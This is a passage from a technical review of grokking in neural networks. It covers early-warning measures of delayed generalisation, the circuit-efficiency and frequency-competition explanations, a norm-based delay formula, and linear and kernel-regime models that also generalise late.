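| Size of the weights | Effective rank at the jump | Effective rank after long training |
|---|---|---|
| 1.00 times the reference size | about 46 | about 42 |
| 1.05 times the reference size | about 48 | about 12 |

At the jump the two look almost identical, and only further training shows that one embedding simplifies and the other does not. (The first network also never quite reached perfect accuracy.)

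The factor of three to five does not hold for every network. In one-layer transformers, the reading at the jump was only about 1.3 to 1.5 times the settled value. With ordinary weight decay instead of a fixed weight size, the median effective rank in the networks without attention fell from 37 to 18 for addition and from 23 to 3 for parity. A value that looks settled may still change. In some runs, the rank stayed at about 22 after the jump and then collapsed to about 4 much later.

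Truong's audit does not undermine the three phases described by Nanda and colleagues, because they had followed restricted and excluded loss through the whole run and Truong tested neither. It does show that the order of events depends on what one measures, so a statement that "the representation" forms before or after generalisation is incomplete without a named measure. Truong contrasts the late fall in rank with a result by Sivasankar (2026), who measured how closely a network's Fourier components work together. That quantity reached its later level about 1,700 steps before the jump on average.

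### Warnings without a known solution

Several groups proposed measures in 2026 that require no knowledge of the finished algorithm, and so could be used during training and on tasks that nobody has reverse-engineered. Golwala (2026), in *ILDR*, compares how far apart the network's internal representations are for examples with different answers and for examples with the same answer. Groups of examples that share an answer should separate from one another before accuracy improves. Golwala argues that weight size usually changes too late to be useful, at or after the jump in accuracy, and that measures based on the spectrum of the weights give little warning.

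Xu (2026), in *Early-Warning Signals of Grokking via Loss-Landscape Geometry*, uses a measure of the shape of the loss around the current weights, called the defect, as an early warning of delayed generalisation. The tasks are translating commands into action sequences and processing nested brackets. The warning begins when the median defect exceeds both ten times its starting level and a fixed minimum of 20. A rule like this can be applied during training, but its value depends on how often it also gives a warning in networks that never generalise.

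Wang, Ying and Kanamori (2026), in *Distributional Spectral Diagnostics for Localizing Grokking Transitions*, report that error rate for modular addition. Their measure uses only the network's outputs on 100 training examples:

1. At each step, record the log-probability that the network gives to the correct answer for each example.
2. Summarise the 100 values by 19 points of their distribution, from the 5th to the 95th percentile.
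3. Over a short window of training, fit a simple linear rule for how these 19 numbers change from one step to the next.
4. Compute the residual, which is the part of the movement that the linear rule fails to reproduce.
5. Raise an alarm if the residual exceeds ten times the run's normal level in two consecutive windows.

A large residual means that the outputs have stopped changing in a simple way. They tested the rule on 17 new runs, five of which showed delayed generalisation and twelve of which did not generalise. They also tried more and less sensitive thresholds:

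| Alarm rule | Delayed runs with an early alarm | Other runs with a false alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Five times the normal level, once | 5 of 5 | 11 of 12 |
| Ten times, in two consecutive windows | 4 of 5 | 6 of 12 |
| Twenty times, once | 2 of 5 | 3 of 12 |

With the main rule, the median alarm came 1,068 steps early, but there were so few runs that the 95% confidence interval is 142 to 2,426 steps. Only four of the ten alarms were correct. Wang and colleagues measure the lead from the alarm to the step where test accuracy reaches 99%, and an observer could have seen accuracy rising before then.

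Wang and colleagues' headline score, an area under the ROC curve (AUROC) of about 0.93, looks much better. It means that a randomly chosen run with delayed generalisation has a higher alarm score than a randomly chosen other run about 93% of the time. But ranking completed runs is easier than choosing one threshold in advance that works for all of them. On a different set of random seeds, the same rule raised almost no alarms and missed every delayed run. They therefore present the measure as a way to find periods worth inspecting and do not claim that it predicts delayed generalisation in general.

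### Scoring a warning as a forecast

Howe argues that earlier work on warning signs skipped this kind of test. A forecast should specify when the change will happen, and researchers should score it on how much notice it gives and how often it is wrong. This scoring requires some runs in which the ability never appears. Howe capped false alarms at 5% of such runs and set many of the rules before collecting the test data.

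On the digit-recognition runs, a combination of several measures gave a median warning of 10,400 steps, about 60% of the delay. When Howe applied the combination to networks trained with interventions, it failed because the interventions disrupted the measures that had kept false alarms low. Another measure, which did not use the digit labels, at first seemed to give 34,200 steps of warning. But it produced false alarms in a follow-up test and turned out to detect mainly whether the experimenter had intervened.

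For the arithmetic tasks, no method stayed within the 5% limit. Some networks formed the right internal structure but never generalised, and they showed stronger signs of progress than successful networks did before they generalised. This is a serious problem for any warning based on how complete the general solution looks.

Howe had more success with induction heads in small language models, where the mechanism was already known. In 30 two-layer transformers that differed only in their random seeds, the time at which the previous-word head formed predicted when each model would learn to continue repeated patterns. The rank correlation was 0.977 (1 would be a perfect ordering), and the median warning was 975 steps, about 15% of training. A rule based on the training loss ranked the models equally well but gave only 50 steps of warning. Howe then applied the forecasting rule, without changing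 it, to 20 new models in two other settings. The ability appeared within the forecast interval in 19 of them.

These forecasts still rely on knowledge of a finished mechanism, but the forecaster got that knowledge from other models and did not have to wait for each new run to end. Knowledge from other runs is not enough to calculate restricted loss, because the frequencies it uses differ from run to run. The induction models also had no long period of memorisation before they generalised, so the successful forecasts do not show that anyone can forecast delayed generalisation.

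Even with a known mechanism, the first version of the rule could easily give false alarms. Howe designed an artificial language in which recording the previous word was useful in its own right, then trained ten models that could not develop the full ability, and the rule gave a false alarm for all ten. Requiring an early improvement in the model's behaviour at the same checkpoint removed every false alarm. In the models that did acquire the ability, the combined signal appeared a median of 1,900 steps beforehand.

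## Why the general solution takes over late

A network that has memorised its training examples already answers them all correctly, so it is not obvious why further training should replace the memorised solution with a general one. *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (Varma, Shah and colleagues, 2023) argues that the general solution needs smaller weights to reach the same loss. Weight decay therefore favours the general solution, but the network takes longer to learn it.

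### A cheaper solution that forms slowly

The team, at Google DeepMind, calls a circuit efficient if it produces large logits from small weights. With weight decay, training lowers the sum of two terms:

$$\text{total} = \text{loss} + \tfrac{\lambda}{2}\,\lVert\theta\rVert^2$$

Here $\lVert\theta\rVert$ is the norm of the weights (the square root of the sum of their squares) and λ is the strength of the decay. Even after memorisation, larger logits reduce the first term, while smaller weights reduce the second. If a network contains two circuits that both fit the training data, training can lower the total by strengthening the more efficient circuit and weakening the other.

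On this account, a delay requires three conditions:

1. Two circuits fit the training data, but only one of them works on unseen data.
2. The general circuit is more efficient than the memorising one.
3. The network learns the general circuit more slowly.

Varma and colleagues used a simulation of two fixed lookup tables to check that these conditions are enough. Both tables give the right answers to the training examples, but on unseen examples the general table is right and the memorising table is confidently wrong. Training adjusts only how strongly each table contributes to the logits. At equal strength, the general table needs half the norm of the memorising table, but its strength grows far more slowly at first.

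In this simulation, the general table began to grow noticeably only around step 2,500. It then displaced the memorising table, and the test loss fell late. When the general table was the less efficient one, it never grew. When both tables could grow equally fast, the test loss fell together with the training loss.

The final balance between the tables follows from a theorem in the same paper. If P is a table's norm at strength 1, its norm at strength w is modelled as $w^{1/\kappa}P$, with κ = 1.2 in the simulation. The total is then lowest when

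$$w \propto P^{-2\kappa/(2-\kappa)} = P^{-3}$$

so a table that needs half the norm ends up eight times as strong. With κ at 2 or above, the most efficient circuit would take over completely.

### The critical amount of data

A memorising circuit has to store each new training example, so it should need larger weights as the training set grows. A general circuit already answers new examples correctly, so it does not have to change. With very few examples, the memorising circuit should need smaller weights than the general one. At some critical dataset size, the two should need weights of the same size.

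Varma and colleagues measured this in one-layer transformers for p = 113. They obtained networks that only memorise by training on random answers, which no rule can predict. For networks that only use the general solution, they trained on large datasets and checked that the clock formula's waves made up over 95% of the size of the logits. As the dataset grew, the memorising networks needed larger norms to produce the same logit, while the norm the general networks needed stayed the same. Results varied widely between random starts, perhaps because some sets of key frequencies are more efficient than others.

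The theory also led the team to predict two effects that, as far as they knew, nobody had reported. In one, which they call ungrokking, a network that has already generalised goes back to memorising if it continues training on fewer examples than the critical size. They trained networks on all 12,769 pairs until accuracy was perfect, then continued with subsets of 390 to 1,494 pairs. On the smaller subsets, test accuracy fell to nearly zero while training accuracy stayed at 100%. The strength of the weight decay made almost no difference to the subset size at which test accuracy dropped. This also follows from the theory, because the critical size depends only on which circuit is more efficient.

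The network already answered every remaining example correctly, so this differs from the common case in which networks forget old skills as they train on new data. It is hard to see why a network would lose a perfect solution under these conditions unless training favours more efficient solutions. The reversal also appeared on many of the nine other tasks tested.

The other predicted effect is semi-grokking, where a network trained near the critical size generalises late and only partly. The theory allows this but does not require it, since one circuit could also take over completely. Of 200 runs with 1,500 to 2,050 training pairs, at least six clearly ended this way, one of them at 83% test accuracy. Many others stayed at a middling accuracy for millions of epochs before generalising fully. In one run with 1,532 pairs, test accuracy reached about 55% at epoch 8 million, stayed there for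 10 million epochs and then rose to 100%.

These results help to interpret the data thresholds that Nanda and colleagues found for the same task:

| Share of all pairs | Training pairs | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | about 1,280 | No generalisation within 40,000 epochs |
| 20% | about 2,550 | No generalisation within 40,000 epochs |
| 30 to 50% | about 3,830 to 6,380 | Delayed generalisation |
| 60% or more | about 7,660 or more | Generalisation without a delay |

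The networks trained on 20% of the pairs had more data than the 1,532-pair network that eventually reached 100%. Their training may have stopped too early, since 40,000 epochs is very short compared with 18 million. The 10% case is less clear because the critical size is not a single number. Networks losing the general solution had about 70% test accuracy with 800 to 1,000 pairs, but a network learning it from scratch needed about 2,000 pairs for the same accuracy. Varma and colleagues conclude that the critical size is "an oversimplified concept", because how training starts and proceeds affects which circuits the network finds.

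The theory explains why the general solution takes over but does little to explain when. It assumes, without explaining why, that the general circuit forms slowly. Varma and colleagues also leave open why the delay grows faster than exponentially as the dataset shrinks.

### Competition between frequencies

To explain how the general circuit forms, He and colleagues studied two-layer networks without attention, mainly with p = 23 and 512 neurons. Before training, each neuron's random weights contain a little of every frequency. Training strengthens one frequency in each neuron and suppresses the others.

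For one frequency in one neuron, let A be its size in the input weights and B its size in the output weights. Let D be the mismatch between the output phase and twice the input phase, which is zero in a finished network. While all the weights are small, these quantities change approximately as follows:

$$\frac{dA}{dt} = 2pAB\cos D, \qquad \frac{dB}{dt} = pA^2\cos D, \qquad \frac{dD}{dt} = -p\Big(4B-\frac{A^2}{B}\Big)\sin D$$

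When the phases match, cos D is 1 and the two sizes reinforce each other. Larger sizes also bring the phases together faster. The frequency that starts large and well aligned therefore outgrows the others. He and colleagues compare this to holding a winning lottery ticket.

A small head start for one frequency can grow into a large lead. If two frequencies are perfectly aligned and $A = \sqrt{2}\,B$ for both, the equations reduce to $dB/dt = 2pB^2$, the same explosive growth as in Barak and colleagues' simplified parity network. If $B$ starts at 1.1 for one frequency and 1 for the other, the second has reached only about 10 when the first reaches 100.

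Ding, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Survival of the Fittest Representation*, had already found experimental evidence of competition, although they measured frequencies across the whole embedding rather than inside single neurons. Three to five frequencies usually survived training. They trained 50 networks from each of ten initial embeddings and found a correlation of 0.85 between a frequency's initial strength and how often it survived. When they changed the strength of single frequencies before training, those made much stronger than the rest survived nearly every time, and those made much weaker rarely did.

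Because the experimenters set the strengths, this is causal evidence that the starting point influences which solution a network learns. The starting point does not entirely determine the solution, however. In another experiment, Ding and colleagues gave two frequencies almost all the initial strength. The strongest frequency always survived, but networks sometimes dropped the second strongest and strengthened frequencies that had started near zero.

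He et al. prove only part of what they observe. Their main theorems about training replace the ReLU with the square function, use every pair as training data and assume very small initial weights. The theorem that the frequency with the smallest mismatch very probably wins also assumes that all frequencies start at the same size. The evidence that a larger initial size helps a frequency win comes from the equations and simulations. For ReLU, they prove that a single training step mainly strengthens a neuron's dominant frequency, with a little leaking into multiples of that frequency.

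The square function is a good substitute for ReLU in a trained network. Accuracy stayed at 100% when the square function replaced ReLU, but fell to about 4% with $x$ or $x^3$. The square function is a less convincing substitute during training, because networks trained with it are often unstable and a few fast-growing neurons come to dominate.

### How neurons cancel one another's errors

A single neuron gives a poor estimate of the sum. With the square function and matching phases, a neuron with frequency k and input phase φ adds an amount to the logit of answer c that is proportional to

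$$\cos^2\!\Big(\tfrac{w_k(a-b)}{2}\Big)\Big[\cos(w_k(a+b-c)) + 2\cos(w_kc+2\varphi) + \cos(w_k(a+b+c)+4\varphi)\Big]$$

Only the first term in the brackets consistently favours the right answer. The other two depend on φ, so they differ from neuron to neuron. They cancel exactly across three equally strong neurons with phases 120° apart, because doubling or quadrupling the phases leaves them 120° apart. The first term does not depend on φ, so it adds up across the three neurons.

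If every possible frequency has a balanced group of neurons like this, all with the same strength, the logits are proportional to

$$-1 + \frac{p}{2}\,[c=a+b] + \frac{p}{4}\,\big([c=2a]+[c=2b]\big)$$

where each square bracket is 1 if the equation holds modulo p and 0 otherwise. For 50 + 80 modulo 113, the right answer, 17, scores 55.5. The answers 100 and 47, which are twice 50 and twice 80, score 27.25, and all the others score −1. These false peaks come from the squared cosine in front of the brackets, which is the weakness of the pizza algorithm in another form. If the weights are large enough, the right answer still gets almost all the probability.

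He and colleagues also built networks by hand with 128 neurons and a fixed scale for the weights. With p = 23, the loss was 1.64 when the neurons used one frequency, about 0.03 on average with four, and almost zero with all 11. Restricting the phases to a fifth of the circle raised the loss to 4.82, which is worse than guessing. Variety in phase therefore matters as well as variety in frequency.

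### Generalisation in two stages

The theorems describe training on the full table, where there are no unseen pairs and so no delay. To study the delay, He and colleagues trained a ReLU network on 75% of the pairs for p = 23, with strong weight decay. They observed three stages but did not prove that training must follow them.

1. **Memorisation, until about step 2,200.** The network first learned pairs such as 3 + 5 whose mirror image, 5 + 3, was also in the training set. Around step 1,000 it got these right and all the other training pairs wrong. It then memorised the others. Several frequencies grew inside each neuron, which produced a noisy version of the wave solution.
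2. **First stage of generalisation, until about step 10,000.** The weights continued to grow, which further reduced the training loss, while weight decay removed the weaker frequencies from each neuron. The test loss dropped sharply.
3. **Second stage of generalisation.** With the training loss close to zero, weight decay became the main influence. The weights shrank, and test accuracy slowly approached 100%.

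In this account, the winning frequencies are already ahead during memorisation, and most of the later improvement comes from removing the competing frequencies. The network therefore does not switch between two unrelated circuits. This account is more specific than the efficiency theory, which does not specify how the memorising circuit works.

The evidence for the stages is fairly limited, however. The network treats a + b and b + a identically, so it answered about 70% of the test pairs correctly as soon as it had finished memorising. The delay concerns only the pairs that were absent from training in both orders, about 37 of the 529.

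The growth of the weights in the first stage of generalisation is also hard to reconcile with a simple version of the efficiency theory. In one run that Varma and colleagues examined, the weight norm peaked around step 200 and was falling well before the test loss began to drop at step 3,500. In He and colleagues' network, the test loss fell while the norm was rising. Weight decay could favour the general solution in both cases, but the norm does not show when that solution will take over. The two studies used different architectures, moduli and learning rates, so the cause of the difference is unclear.

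### Deriving the waves from the data

He and colleagues broke the weights down into waves because earlier studies had found waves in trained networks. In *Probability-Signature Dynamics*, Wang, Yao and colleagues (2026) start from the training data instead and ask which of its statistics determine the first changes to a network with small weights. For modular addition, the most important statistic is how often each combination of b and the answer occurs for a given a.

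The waves then follow from the structure of the task:

1. For a fixed a, the answer is b shifted by a places around the circle of remainders.
2. Two shifts can take place in either order with the same result. A standard theorem then guarantees that all the shifts share one set of basic patterns, each of which a shift merely multiplies by a number.
3. If a shift of one place multiplies a pattern F by ω, then F(n + 1) = ωF(n). After p places the pattern is back where it started, so $\omega^p = 1$. The only patterns that satisfy this are a constant and waves that complete a whole number of cycles in p places.

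The approximate training equations separate into one small system for each frequency when they are written in terms of these waves. He and colleagues had chosen the waves in advance, and this separation justifies their choice.

The derivation also gives weight decay a specific role. A frequency's growth depends on the product of two sizes, while weight decay removes a fixed share of each size. If the frequency has the same size m in the weights for a, for b and for the answer, and the phases match, then

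$$\frac{dm}{dt} = Cm^2 - \lambda m$$

where C is a constant set by the task and the activation function. A frequency grows only if m is above λ/C and otherwise dies out. Weight decay therefore acts as a survival threshold, and the random start decides which neurons and frequencies pass it.

Wang and colleagues tested different strengths of weight decay on 80% of the pairs for p = 113, after replacing 10% of the training answers with random ones:

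| Weight decay λ | Result |
|---|---|
| 0 | Fits all the training answers, including the random ones, but test accuracy is 0% |
| 0.0001 | Fits nearly all the training answers and generalises |
| 0.0005 | Generalises and ignores the random answers |
| 0.001 | Training does not converge |

The method can also predict the patterns for other operations. For exclusive-or, which compares two numbers digit by digit in binary, the shared patterns consist only of +1s and −1s. Wang and colleagues trained networks on this operation with the numbers 0 to 63 and found neurons that developed those patterns. This supports the theory better than another explanation of the waves in modular addition would, because researchers already knew to look for those waves.

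Another of their findings may help explain why memorisation comes first. During the first 100 epochs, the loss fell faster on the randomly answered pairs than on the correct ones. A randomly answered pair shares an input and an answer with about two other examples on average, and such examples reinforce one another early in training. Correct pairs can't reinforce one another this way, because in modular addition two pairs with the same a and different b never have the same answer. So a network can make faster initial progress on data without a rule. But the result concerns random answers, whereas in ordinary delayed generalisation the network memorises correct ones.

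The theory covers only the leading terms of the training equations while the weights are small, and Wang and colleagues do not claim that it holds throughout training. Like the theorems of He and colleagues, it starts from the full addition table and treats missing pairs as a source of error. It therefore explains why waves appear but does not predict how long a network will take to generalise.

### A formula for the delay

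*The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking*, from March 2026, addresses the timing directly. It relates the delay to how much the weights have to shrink:

$$T_{\text{gen}} - T_{\text{mem}} = \Theta\!\left(\frac{1}{\gamma}\log\frac{V_{\text{mem}}}{V_{\text{gen}}}\right)$$

$V_{\text{mem}}$ is the sum of the squared weights when the network has memorised its training data, and $V_{\text{gen}}$ is the same sum after it has generalised. The rate γ describes how fast the weights shrink, and is at least the learning rate multiplied by the weight decay strength. The symbol Θ means that the delay lies between two constant multiples of the expression, so the formula shows how the delay scales but doesn't give an exact number of steps.

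The logarithm appears because weight decay removes a fixed share of the weights at each step, so the time they take to shrink from one size to another depends on the ratio between the sizes. In the experiments reported with the formula, this ratio ranged from 7.5 to 28.5. With γ = 0.001, the expression inside Θ is therefore about 2,000 to 3,350 steps. Doubling either the weight decay or the learning rate should halve the delay.

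The proof assumes that the general solution has smaller weights than the memorised one, that weight decay is neither too weak nor too strong, and that the network can memorise the data before its weights shrink. It also treats the network as approximately linear near the memorised solution. Formally, this requires a width well above 2,000, but the networks in the experiments had a width of 128. The paper's evidence for this approximation is that an exponential curve fits the shrinking weights almost perfectly (R² above 0.999). This fit supports the description of how the weights shrink, but it is only indirect evidence that the rest of the proof applies.

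The reported tests cover 293 training runs. The delay's predicted relationship with weight decay fits with R² = 0.97, and its predicted relationship with the learning rate fits with R² = 0.92. The delay correlates at 0.91 with the logarithm of the ratio. The lack of a delay on sparse parity also matches the theory, because the weights grew after memorisation in those runs. AdamW, a training method that adapts the step for each weight, reliably produced delayed generalisation at settings where plain gradient descent never did. Forecasts made from the formula at the time of memorisation missed the actual delay by 34.6% on average over 60 random seeds.

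The formula is hard to reconcile with the effect of training set size, however. Varma and colleagues found that memorising more examples takes larger weights, while the general solution needs weights of the same size as before. A larger training set should therefore increase the ratio and lengthen the delay, but in practice it shortens or eliminates the delay. The formula could still hold if networks with more data have already built much of the general solution by the time they finish memorising, which would make $V_{\text{mem}}$ smaller. Predicting the delay from the amount of data would then require a separate theory of how fast the general solution forms.

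The length of the delay raises a similar problem. In Nanda and colleagues' main p = 113 run, weight decay also shrank each weight by 0.1% per step, and about 8,000 epochs passed between memorisation and the drop in test loss. If the constant hidden in Θ were 1, a delay that long would require the squared weights to shrink by a factor of about 3,000. Either the constant is considerably larger for that run, or something other than shrinking weights causes much of the delay.

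### Delays without weight decay

Power and colleagues saw the delay in a division run without weight decay, so weight decay cannot be necessary for it. Varma and colleagues call this the biggest limitation of their theory, and add that delays without weight decay are longer and often much harder to produce.

Varma and colleagues suspect that training favours efficient solutions even without weight decay, though less strongly. Lyu and Li (2019), whom they cite, showed for a broad class of networks that gradient descent by itself tends towards solutions in which the right answer's score exceeds the others by a large margin relative to the size of the weights. If this preference and weight decay add up, weakening the decay would lengthen the delay without making it infinite. That fits the observations, but Varma and colleagues did not test it. The delay formula does not cover this case, because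 its derivation requires a minimum amount of weight decay.

Thilak and colleagues (2022) propose that such delays come from sudden spikes in the loss that adaptive training methods can cause. Varma and colleagues reply that most of their runs had no spikes but still generalised late. Spikes are therefore not necessary for the delay when weight decay is present, but they could still matter without it.

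Wang and colleagues' network failed to generalise at λ = 0. This shows how much weight decay helps in that setting, but it does not rule out late generalisation without weight decay on clean data. A tenth of the network's training answers were random, so it could fit the training data perfectly only by memorising some of it. The training run also had a fixed length, and delays without weight decay can be very long.

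Weight decay thus affects which solution the network ends up with and how soon, but it cannot be the only cause of the delay. He and colleagues mention another line of research, in which the proposed cause is a shift from the kernel regime, where a network's internal features hardly change, to a later regime where it learns new ones.

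## Delayed generalisation where there is no algorithm to find

Some models generalise late even though they contain no algorithm to find. *Grokking in Linear Estimators* (Levi, Beck and Bar Sinai, 2023) reports delayed generalisation in a model that only computes a weighted sum of its inputs, with no hidden features or circuits. *Grokking Beyond Neural Networks* (2023) reports the same for linear models and for Gaussian processes, a statistical method that has no neurons. If delayed generalisation can occur without an algorithm, then finding one in a network that generalised late does not show that the algorithm contributed to the delay.

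### A linear model worked through

In Levi and colleagues' setup, a "teacher" multiplies each of d input numbers by a fixed weight and adds up the results. A "student" of the same form has to learn those weights from N examples, whose inputs are random draws from a normal distribution. The student's error on an input x is $D\cdot x$, where D is the list of differences between the student's weights and the teacher's.

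1. The training loss is the average squared error on the N examples, and the test loss is the average over all possible inputs:

$$L_{\text{train}} = D^{T}\Sigma D, \qquad L_{\text{test}} = \lVert D\rVert^2$$

Here Σ is the covariance matrix of the training inputs, which records how much they vary in each direction. Over all possible inputs the variance is 1 in every direction, but a finite sample varies more in some directions than in others.

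2. Split D into parts $D_i$ along the independent directions of Σ, and let $\nu_i$ be the variance of the training inputs in direction i. Gradient descent with learning rate η shrinks each part at its own rate:

$$D_i(t) = D_i(0)\,e^{-2\eta\nu_i t}$$

3. Put this back into the two losses:

$$L_{\text{train}} = \sum_i \nu_i\, D_i(0)^2 e^{-4\eta\nu_i t}, \qquad L_{\text{test}} = \sum_i D_i(0)^2 e^{-4\eta\nu_i t}$$

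The two sums differ only by the factor $\nu_i$. In a direction where the training examples barely vary, the student learns slowly, and its remaining error adds little to the training loss but counts in full towards the loss on new inputs.

Suppose there are only two directions, with variances of 1 and 0.01, and the student starts with an error of 1 in each. By the time ηt reaches 2, the training loss has fallen from 1.01 to about 0.01. The test loss has only fallen from 2 to 0.92, because the error in the low-variance direction has barely changed.

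With many directions, the variances range from $(1-\sqrt{\lambda})^2$ to $(1+\sqrt{\lambda})^2$, where λ = d/N, or from 0.0026 to 3.8 when λ = 0.9. If there are far more examples than input numbers, all the variances are close to 1 and there is no delay. As λ approaches 1, the delay grows without limit. When λ is above 1, the examples do not vary in some directions, and without weight decay the student never learns those directions. A model with no circuits therefore has the same three outcomes as the p = 113 transformers, which generalised at once, late or not at all depending on how much data they had.

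### What the cut-off does

The student outputs a number, so "accuracy" needs a definition. Levi and colleagues count an answer as correct if its squared error is below a threshold ε. The errors follow a normal distribution whose variance is the loss L, which gives

$$\text{accuracy} = \mathrm{erf}\!\left(\sqrt{\frac{\epsilon}{2L}}\right)$$

Accuracy reaches about 95% when L falls to ε/4. The training loss gets there first, and the delay is the time the test loss needs to catch up. For λ = 0.9, η = 0.01 and ε = 0.001, which are among the settings Levi and colleagues used, their formulas give approximately:

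| Step | Training loss | Training accuracy | Test loss | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.0011 | 66% | 0.051 | 11% |
| 2,400 | 0.00025 | 95% | 0.022 | 17% |
| 10,000 | 0.000013 | 100% | 0.0025 | 47% |
| 20,000 | 0.0000016 | 100% | 0.00040 | 89% |
| 23,000 | 0.0000010 | 100% | 0.00025 | 95% |

The test loss falls from the first step, and nothing special happens to the student around step 23,000. On the logarithmic time axis common in this field, the slow rise in test accuracy looks like a late jump. With a threshold of 0.1 instead of 0.001, training accuracy would reach 95% around step 130 and test accuracy around step 2,100. The same training run would then show a delay of about 2,000 steps instead of 20,000. Levi and colleagues conclude that the jump in their model is an artefact of how they define accuracy, not a move from memorisation to understanding.

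As it stands, this explanation does not apply to modular addition. In the linear model without weight decay, the test loss changes at the rate $-4\eta L_{\text{train}}$, so it can never rise. In the division run of Power and colleagues, the error on unseen examples rose for most of the delay, and in the main run of Nanda and colleagues, the test loss itself dropped suddenly. The cut-off therefore cannot fully explain what happened in those networks.

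Cut-offs still affect how long a delay appears to be. In *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking*, Manir and Rupa (2026) trained networks to add modulo 97 on 20% of the pairs and measured the time between 99% training accuracy and 99% test accuracy. In their first run the delay was 32,000 steps, and test accuracy then settled at 99.35%. With a cut-off of 99.5%, the same run would have counted as never generalising. When they trained this kind of network from five random starts, four had delays of 20,000, 26,000, 32,000 and 210,000 steps, and the fifth did not reach 99% within the budget.

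They also describe the 19.9% test accuracy during the plateau as near chance, but guessing among 97 answers would give about 1%. The accuracy is probably higher because this network, like that of He and colleagues, treats a + b and b + a identically, and about 20% of the test pairs appear in the training set in reverse order.

### Slow directions and weak signals

Other simple models produce a delay in other ways. *Grokking at the Edge of Linear Separability* (2024) finds long delays in a solvable classification model when the training points are close to the threshold at which a flat boundary could separate them all from the origin. These delays occur without weight decay, spikes in the loss or rounding errors. *To Grok Grokking* (2026) proves that a delay can occur in ridge regression, which is linear regression with a penalty on large weights.

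Vedantam, Das and Lakshminarayanan (2026), in *On the Dynamics of Delayed Generalization in Linear Models*, study a linear classifier whose answers are either right or wrong, so the delay does not depend on an error threshold. The ideal boundary passes through the origin. Early in training, all the examples influence the learned boundary. Later, only those closest to it matter, because the loss on the others has become tiny. If one class has more of these close examples, they push the boundary away from the origin. It then moves back very slowly, because its distance from the origin is $|b|/\lVert w\rVert$, where the offset b stays roughly constant and the weights w grow only with the logarithm of time.

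Vedantam and colleagues found that such a classifier reached 100% accuracy on ordinary test points within about 100 epochs. On points very near the boundary, its accuracy fell to 50% and took up to about a million epochs to recover. They acknowledge that they do not observe grokking in its usual form. Their result suggests that the choice of test examples can create a delay, but it is weaker evidence that linear models explain the delay in networks.

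A model by Gning and Dohmatob (2026), in *Statistical Vignettes on the Grokking Phenomenon*, comes closer to feature learning. Each input contains one weak but perfectly reliable signal, $\epsilon y$, where y is the correct label (+1 or −1), along with d random numbers z that have nothing to do with the label. The model computes

$$f(x) = uv\,\epsilon y + w\cdot z$$

and has to learn u, v and w. The weights w quickly fit much of the training data through chance correlations. The signal's contribution, $\theta = \epsilon uv$, grows slowly because u and v start small and each grows in proportion to the other, as in the simplified parity network of Barak and colleagues. Test accuracy depends only on the ratio of θ to the size of w.

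Without weight decay, and with fewer random numbers than examples, the time needed to reach a chosen test accuracy is approximately

$$T \approx \frac{1}{2(1-\gamma)\epsilon}\,\log\frac{(1-\theta_0)\,\delta}{\theta_0\,(1-\delta)}$$

where γ is d divided by the number of examples, $\theta_0$ is the starting value of θ, and δ is the value it must reach. For γ = 0.9, ε = 0.01 and a target of 95%, δ is 0.83. Starting from $\theta_0$ = 0.001, the delay is about 4,250 units of time, compared with about 1,900 from $\theta_0$ = 0.1. Halving the signal strength doubles it.

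Weight decay makes this delay longer, and too much of it prevents the model from ever reaching the target. In the delay formula based on weight norms, doubling the weight decay halves the delay. So two systems with the same learning curves can respond in opposite ways to an increase in weight decay. Gning and Dohmatob also distinguish learning the signal from generalising. When there are almost as many random numbers as examples, θ can be close to its final value while leftover noise in w keeps test accuracy low for much longer.

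This model receives the useful feature as a separate input and only has to amplify it, whereas a network that learns modular addition has to build its own features.

### From fixed features to learned ones

Kumar, Bordelon and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking as the Transition from Lazy to Rich Training Dynamics*, propose that the delay comes from building those features late. If the weights move very little from their starting values $w_0$, a network behaves approximately like a linear model:

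$$f(w,x) \approx f(w_0,x) + \nabla_w f(w_0,x)\cdot(w-w_0)$$

In the kernel regime, also called lazy training, the network can fit its training data, but it predicts new cases using the neural tangent kernel, a fixed measure of how similar two inputs are, set by the network's random starting weights. If that measure suits the task, the network generalises at once. Otherwise it generalises only after its weights have moved far enough to change its features.

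Multiplying a network's output by a large number α puts the network in this regime. For example, suppose a model with one weight, $f = \alpha(w^2-1)$, starts at w = 1 and has to output 1. With α = 1, the weight has to grow to 1.41. With α = 100, it only has to reach 1.005, so the model fits its example with almost no change to its weight.

Kumar and colleagues tested the idea on networks that learn a quadratic function of D input numbers. A network limited to its initial kernel needs a number of examples that grows as D², while one that learns features needs only about D. When the number of examples was between those amounts, networks with a large α generalised late, and lowering α removed the delay. They trained the networks without weight decay, and the total size of the weights rose during training.

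Another experiment kept α and the inputs the same and varied how well the training labels matched the initial kernel. The experimenters ranked the patterns that the kernel can express from easiest to hardest and used one of them as the labels in each run. With the easiest pattern, training and test loss fell together. With the 70th, the test loss fell late, and with the 100th, the network did not generalise. The experimenters did not use the network's final procedure to produce these three outcomes.

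They also repeated the experiment of Nanda and colleagues with the same type of one-layer transformer. Changing α alone could lengthen the delay or, at α = 0.15, almost eliminate it. This is causal evidence from the network that the clock account is based on. It does not isolate the effect of the kernel regime, though, because a larger α also lets smaller weights produce the same logits, which changes the effect of weight decay. Their two-layer networks for addition modulo 23 avoid this problem because they had no weight decay. The weights of those networks grew, and α still controlled the delay.

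On this account, large starting weights delay generalisation by keeping a network close to its linear approximation. *A Theoretical Framework for Grokking* (2025) describes training as a fast approach to the kernel solution followed by a slow drift, which weight decay can trigger or speed up, towards a better solution. *Position* (2025) goes further and treats the delay as a special case of a badly chosen starting point. *What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?* (2025), however, calls the causal role of weight size unclear.

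Kumar and colleagues do not predict how long the transition takes, and they say that the role of adaptive training methods remains poorly understood. Their account also cannot explain every delay. The linear student has fixed features, so it never leaves the kernel regime, yet it generalises late.

### Why a fixed kernel fails at modular addition

*Why Do You Grok?* (Mohamadi, Li and colleagues, 2024) explains why the kernel regime is poorly suited to modular addition. It proves that a broad class of kernel methods must train on at least a constant fraction of all p² pairs, however large p is, to achieve a low error on unseen pairs. The class covers methods that treat the number symbols as interchangeable, so that renaming the numbers in the training data only renames the predictions. Ordinary networks also treat the symbols as interchangeable at the start of training, because they receive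 each number as an arbitrary symbol.

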